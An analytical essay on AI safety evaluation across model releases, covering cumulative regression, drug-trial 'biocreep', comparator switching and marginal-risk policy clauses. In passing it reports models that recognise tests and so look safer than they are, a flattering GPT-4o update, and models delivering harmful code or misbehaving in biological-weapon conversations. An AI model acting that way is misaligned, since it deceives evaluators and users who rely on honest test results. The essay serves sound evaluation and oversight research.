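When use is growing, the new model's total harm should be compared with the harm the old model would have caused over the same period, not with the harm it caused before the release. Suppose each million uses causes one unit of harm with either model. Use of the old model would grow from 10 million to 12 million a year, but a better and cheaper successor would raise it to 15 million. Keeping the old model would then cause 12 units of harm a year, and replacing it would cause 15. The release adds 3 units, and the new model would have to be 20% less harmful per use to avoid adding any.

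The reply is weakest when the developer could withdraw both models. If the most harm anyone should accept is 5 units, a new model that causes 12 is unacceptable even if its predecessor caused 15. Developers can realistically withdraw models that run on their own servers. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days.

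Withdrawing both models would deprive users of a useful tool, and some would turn to rivals. If half of the 12 million uses moved to an equally risky competitor, 6 units of harm would remain. These drawbacks are a reason to consider less drastic measures too, such as stronger filters on both models or restricted access to their riskiest functions. The comparison should still include all of these options, because a developer that chose to keep the unsafe baseline on sale can't treat its continued presence as beyond its control.

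When withdrawal would do more harm than good, the developer can release the successor as the better of two unsatisfactory options. It should say so, instead of calling the new model safe, and set a date by which it will either assess the successor independently of the comparison or restrict it. Otherwise the successor will soon become the next baseline because it compared favorably with its predecessor, even though there is still no evidence that either model was safe.

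## How small regressions add up over many releases

If "no worse than the last model" meant exactly that, a chain of such findings could go on forever without risk rising. If model B is at least as safe as A, and C is at least as safe as B, then C is at least as safe as A. But no test can prove that two models are exactly equal, so developers allow a margin, and the margins add up. If B may fail 0.2 percentage points more often than A, and C may fail 0.2 points more often than B, then C may fail 0.4 points more often than A. With a margin of $\delta$ and a failure rate of $p_0$ for the original model, $n$ sound comparisons in a row guarantee only that

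$$p_n < p_0 + n\delta$$

Cumulative regression is the total worsening over a series of releases, each of which passed as "no worse" than the last.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the original model fails 1% of the time. If each of ten successors uses the full margin of 0.2 percentage points over its predecessor, the tenth fails 3% of the time. If each release is instead 5% riskier than the one before, the risk after twenty releases is $1.05^{20} \approx 2.65$ times as high. At Anthropic's 2026 pace of one launch every 23 days, twenty launches take about fifteen months. Within a single product line, with six to nine weeks between models, twenty launches would take about two to three and a half years.

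Confidence that every comparison is right also shrinks as releases accumulate. If a developer is 98% sure of each of twenty comparisons and the errors are independent, it can be about 67% sure ($0.98^{20}$) that all twenty are right. In the worst case, no two errors occur together, and the figure falls to 60%. If a single blind spot would cause all the errors together, confidence stays at 98%, but in the remaining 2% of cases every comparison is wrong.

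These figures are limits rather than forecasts. A model that is worse by the full margin has only a 5% chance of passing a proper non-inferiority test, so ten such models in a row would almost never pass. Some releases also improve on their predecessors. If each release were equally likely to raise or lower the failure rate by 0.05 points, twenty releases would typically change it by about 0.2 points in either direction, rather than raise it by a full point.

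Regressions accumulate only if something keeps pushing models in the same direction, as user complaints could. Users complain when a chatbot refuses an innocent request, but hardly anyone complains about getting the harmful answer they asked for. A developer that responds to complaints after every launch might therefore make each model slightly more permissive than the last.

### Why nobody notices

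Suppose each release raises the failure rate by 0.05 percentage points, starting from 1%. The developer runs 30,600 trials on each model and uses a one-sided test at the 5% level to check for an increase. The table shows the chance that the test detects an increase.

| Releases since the original | True failure rate | Detected against the predecessor | Detected against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
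| 1 | 1.05% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 1.15% | 14% | 56% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 14% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.50% | 13% | Over 99.9% |

By the tenth release, the failure rate has risen by half. If the developer compared each model only with its predecessor, using fresh trials each time, there is a 58% chance that the ten tests raised at most one alarm. A single alarm would not look suspicious, because ten tests have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm even if the models never get worse. Comparing the tenth release directly with the original model would almost certainly detect the rise, using no more trials than any one of the ten tests.

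A non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.2 points is harder to pass, and the first of these releases would pass it only 58% of the time. If the developer ran four times as many trials, the same release would pass 98% of the time. That result is correct, because a worsening of 0.05 points is within the margin. More precise comparisons with the predecessor therefore don't prevent a slow decline in steps this small.

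### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this effect in drug trials "biocreep". When a treatment for a deadly disease exists, giving trial patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with an existing one and allow it to be slightly less effective. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the worry that if each newly approved drug becomes the comparator for the next, drugs could get weaker with every generation until regulators approve one that works no better than a placebo.

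Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of drug trials. Each chain began with a placebo trial of an effective drug, where patients on the placebo suffered the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs followed. A new drug passed if the data showed with confidence that it kept at least half of the current standard's effect, and it could then become the standard. They ran 1,000 chains for each set of conditions and counted those that approved an ineffective drug, meaning one for which the placebo rate was at most 1.1 times the drug rate.

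| Conditions | Chains that approved an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| New drugs slightly weaker than the original on average | 0.6% |
| The same, but fewer patients respond to any of the drugs in each successive trial | 1.9% |
| New drugs much weaker than the original on average | 6.0% |
| The same, with fewer patients responding | 16.3% |
| New drugs slightly weaker than the current standard on average, with fewer patients responding | 19.2% |
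| The same, but researchers treat the standard's estimated effect as exact | 35.2% |

Biocreep was rare as long as each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial and the researchers used the right statistics. Larger trials helped much less when fewer and fewer patients responded. With five times as many recorded outcomes, the 6.0% in the table fell to 1.0%, but the 16.3% fell only to 10.2%.

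The rise from 1.9% to 19.2% is the most relevant result for AI. The only difference between the two cases is whether new drugs vary around a fixed level or around the current standard. An AI developer usually starts from the previous model's data and methods, so a decline in one model can become the starting point for the next. The comparison isn't exact, because developers try to make each model safer, whereas the simulated drugs were weaker on average by design.

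Chains that went wrong also tended to begin with a trial that overestimated the original drug's effect. A too favourable assessment of the first AI model would likewise make all its successors look safer than they are.

### Has biocreep happened?

Non-inferiority trials in medicine apparently do not, on average, lead to "biocreep", a gradual loss of efficacy as each new treatment is accepted for being only slightly worse than the last. Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues (2010), in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, combined 175 comparisons from published trials. The average relative risk was 0.994, where 1 means the new treatment and the standard did equally well. Typical margins would have allowed a relative risk of 1.31. Published trials may be skewed towards favourable results, but Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger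 of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, traced results for 63 of 74 completed trials in public registers and found that the new treatments did slightly better on average. They concluded that biocreep is "not imminent, at least on average".

Non-inferiority margins did little to protect medicine from biocreep, the gradual decline in effectiveness as each new treatment is compared with a slightly worse predecessor. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) used the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials to simulate what would happen if 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard. On average, 52% of the treatments that passed were still worse. Medicine seems to have avoided biocreep mainly because companies brought reasonably good drugs to trial. The quality of successive AI releases may likewise depend more on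 what developers build than on the comparisons they run afterwards.

Duro, Julious and Ren (2022), in *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, examined 236 meta-analyses and found that treatment effects change over time, with the latest trial showing an effect about 12% smaller than earlier ones. It is therefore doubtful that the constant effects that kept biocreep rare in the simulations hold in practice. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* (2021) also warns of biocreep in heart stents and valves, where manufacturers test each generation against the last with remarkably wide margins.

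Sloppy trials make small regressions easier to miss. When patients in a drug trial switch to the other treatment, the two groups become more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020), if 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%. An unreliable grader likewise makes two AI models look more alike. If it misses 30% of failures in both models, a true difference of 0.3 points in their failure rates is measured as 0.21.

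The FDA Law Blog reported in a headline that GAO had found no evidence of biocreep. But GAO also explains that such evidence is hard to get because, without a placebo group, nobody can tell how much of the original effect is left. AI developers don't have this problem, because they can rerun the original model at any time without withholding treatment from patients.

### Do AI models drift?

Results over three or more versions of AI models show no consistent improvement or decline. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios, attempts to deliver harmful code became rarer from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, but rose from none to about a third of runs over three OpenAI models. The Llama models' compliance with harmful requests stayed close to zero from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1.

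Slow drift could still go undetected. Any competent comparison would catch a rise as steep as the one in the OpenAI models, but a test of 100 scenarios could not reveal a rise from 1% to 1.5%. Newer models that are better at recognising tests may also appear to be improving when they are not.

Verbal ratings can also hide a gradual increase. Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low" from February to July 2026, even when it noted a rise while assessing new models. The risk can rise several times before the label has to change, and readers can't add up the increases if they aren't given as numbers.

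### How changing the comparator hides a trend

A developer with several product lines can make a decline disappear by comparing across them. In this invented example, every published comparison is true:

| Release | Failure rate | Compared with | Published finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 1 | 1.0% | Nothing (full reassessment) | Acceptable |
| Small 1 | 1.5% | Nothing (full reassessment for limited uses) | Acceptable |
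| Large 2 | 1.3% | Small 1 | Safer |
| Large 3 | 1.5% | Small 1 | No worse |

The large model now fails 50% more often than it did, and the increase isn't recorded in any document. Without a margin, this trick can at most make every model as bad as the worst one. Adding a margin removes that limit, so the highest failure rate can keep rising.

Anthropic did something milder when it compared Opus 5 with Mythos Preview on covert ability, instead of with more recent models that had scored lower. Anthropic disclosed this, and the choice may have been reasonable, but a series of such choices would make a trend hard to see.

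A bad release can also make the next one look good. Fable 5.1 behaved inappropriately in 27% of long API test conversations about biological weapons, up from 6% for Fable 5. If a successor scored 20%, its developer could truthfully report an improvement over Fable 5.1, even though the rate would be more than three times Fable 5's.

Changing the weights between hazards from one release to the next causes similar trouble, even with no margin. Suppose a model causes 6 units of harm from fraud and 6 from stalking. The developer counts fraud three times as heavily as stalking and accepts an update with 5 units from fraud and 8 from stalking, because the weighted total falls from 24 to 23. For the next release, it counts stalking three times as heavily as fraud and accepts 7 and 7, because that total falls from 29 to 28. After two updates, both harms are higher than at the start. A developer that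 trades hazards against each other therefore has to keep the same weights for every release or compare the latest model with the original.

### When companies compare themselves with rivals

So far the baseline has been the developer's own earlier model. A company can also argue that its model adds little risk because rivals have already released something as dangerous. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. The company treats the dangers from rivals' systems as unavoidable, so its own systems look less risky by comparison.

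Arguing that a model is no worse than a rival's is weaker than the arguments discussed so far, because the rival's model may never have been judged acceptable. The comparison can support the claim that releasing the model makes little difference, but not the claim that the model is safe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has a section on marginal risk. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained in April 2025, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It attached four conditions:

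- OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the clause may change or be removed. OpenAI has also moved towards arguments that don't depend on rivals. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

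Anthropic's clause, in version 3.4 of its policy from July 2026, applies instead when Anthropic determines that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds. Anthropic must then explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but if the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

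Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. This is valuable because it keeps the marginal argument from being mistaken for a finding that the model is safe. But unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's does not require the company to stay more protective than its rivals. Other parts of the policy set some minimum standards, including a commitment to maintain Anthropic's current protections against known chemical and biological weapons.

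These clauses have loosened over time. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has set a lower baseline for future safeguards and plans to adopt some stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

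### The arguments for and against marginal risk

Anthropic's case rests on a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others go ahead, the least careful developers set the pace, the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen when it wrote the policy. Williams and Freund largely accept the argument, and they would rather the company state such constraints honestly than promise a pause it would not keep.

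The argument has some force for a single company, but it greatly understates the total harm when every company uses it. Suppose ten companies sell equally unsafe models, and attackers using them cause 100 units of harm a year. If one company withdraws its model, most of its attackers switch to another, and the harm falls only to 99. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds 1 unit, which makes 10 units across all ten companies, but withdrawing all the models would prevent 100.

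Comparisons between companies can also form a chain. If every company may be 5% riskier than the riskiest model on the market, each release by any of them can raise the limit for all the others. Five companies with ten launches a year each could take up to fifty steps in a year, which would multiply the risk by about 11.5 ($1.05^{50}$). OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would prevent this, because the company could never set a new low in protection. The requirement works only if OpenAI can judge a rival's safeguards accurately from outside, and companies publish few of the details needed to do that.

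Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared. Williams and Freund point out that such clauses also reward a company for arguing that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. A rival's risk isn't entirely "unavoidable" if the company's own releases help drive the race. One commitment in Anthropic's policy encourages stronger safeguards instead. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable cost.

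### A fixed anchor

The simplest remedy for drift is to compare each new model with a fixed anchor, the same old model every time, as well as with its predecessor. The total worsening then has to stay within one margin, however many releases there have been. A model that has drifted by the full 0.2 points has only a 5% chance of passing, whether it drifted over one release or ten. This requires running one more model on each test, a small expense compared with testing with human experts.

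The developer could keep the total regression over ten releases within 0.2 points by tightening the margin for each release to 0.02 points. The required number of trials grows with the inverse square of the margin, so each comparison would then need about three million trials per model instead of 30,600.

A fixed anchor, even a new one, allows later gains to be lost. If models improve from the anchor's 1% failure rate to 0.4%, a later model can go back to 1% and still match the anchor. FDA officials told GAO that later drug trials would most likely keep using the original comparator unless a newer drug had proved superior. An AI developer could likewise set a separate anchor for each hazard and replace it only with a model that has proved safer on that hazard.

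An anchor's failure rate may also rise after the developer judges it acceptable, because people find new ways around an old model's safeguards. Suppose a new trick raises the anchor's rate from 1% to 4%. A new model that fails 3% of the time now beats the anchor, although its rate is three times what the developer originally accepted. The developer therefore has to keep the original rate as a limit too. *A victim of its own progress* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers testing migraine drugs tie their margins at least partly to the comparator's original placebo trials.

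The anchor becomes less informative as newer models grow more capable, because it may be unable to cause a new kind of harm and may be much worse at recognising tests. Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits in the browser test, while Opus 5, released two months later, produced 99. If Opus 4.8 were the anchor, every later model as strong as Opus 5 would fail the comparison on hacking. That result would be correct, and the right response would be to assess the hazard in absolute terms. But developers will be tempted to declare the anchor out of date and pick a stronger one, which would remove the protection just when the comparison had detected an increased hazard. Requiring a full reassessment before a new anchor can be adopted would prevent that.

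### A limit on total regression

A developer can also set a numerical limit on how much each hazard may worsen in total between full reassessments. A release that would exceed the limit needs a full reassessment, even if it is barely worse than its predecessor. The additionality criterion in European railway law is looser. It requires companies to consider earlier small changes but sets no limit on their combined effect.

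The developer should measure the total change directly against the anchor instead of adding up the published steps. Even if nothing has changed, each comparison of two models with 30,600 trials has an upper confidence bound of about 0.13 points on average, so adding ten such bounds gives 1.3 points of apparent worsening. Combining the ten differences properly, with fresh trials for each comparison, still gives a bound of about 0.42 points, three times the bound from a direct comparison with the anchor.

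People may come to treat the limit as an allowance. For example, a product team that knows it has 0.15 points left could use them to release a model that refuses less. The developer can discourage this by requiring a reason for every known regression, even those within the limit. No limit of this kind works for the rarest and worst harms, because if every test finds zero failures, there are no measured regressions to add up. The developer has to limit other things instead, such as capability scores, new tools or the number of users.

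### Full reassessment by date or by event

A full reassessment ends the chain of comparisons between successive models, so the amount of risk that can build up depends on the time between reassessments. At one launch every 23 days, there would be about eight launches in six months. If each model were 5% riskier than the last, risk would rise by 48% before the next full reassessment. A three-month interval would reduce that increase to about 22%, but Anthropic found three months too short for thorough testing.

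A schedule alone also misses sudden changes. If a developer releases a model with a new base and new tools a week after a reassessment, the old verdict may stand for almost half a year. So some events should bring the date forward:

- a new base model
- new tools or much wider access
- a clear jump in capability
- a serious incident
- reaching the limit on total regression

Each of these needs a definition that someone outside the product team can check. Railway companies judge fewer than 5% of their changes significant, and an AI developer under pressure to launch would have similar reasons to judge a change insignificant.

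The reassessment also has to be independent of the earlier comparisons. If it relies on the argument that earlier models with similar training caused no trouble, it becomes another comparison with predecessors. Repeating the same tests would miss the same kinds of problems. A full reassessment should therefore include some new methods and outside testers, which is why it costs so much.

### Keeping old models and old tests

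All these comparisons require the developer to keep the anchor in working order. Storing the weights is cheap. Running them years later is harder, because the developer also needs the old system prompt, safeguards, reasoning settings and tools, along with software that still runs the model the same way. If a change in that software alters the model's behavior, the comparison measures that change too. Saved answers avoid this problem, and a new grader can score them, but they can't show how the old model would respond to a new attack. The developer also has to keep guarding the old weights, because they are still worth stealing.

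Old tests become less reliable as their questions leak into training data, directly or through discussions of the results. Newer models then score better without being safer. This bias favours the new model every time, so it can hide the slow decline that the developer is looking for. A developer can keep part of each test secret, use it only for comparisons with the anchor, and write fresh questions of the same kind to run on both models. If the new model's advantage disappears on the fresh questions, the model had probably learned the old ones.
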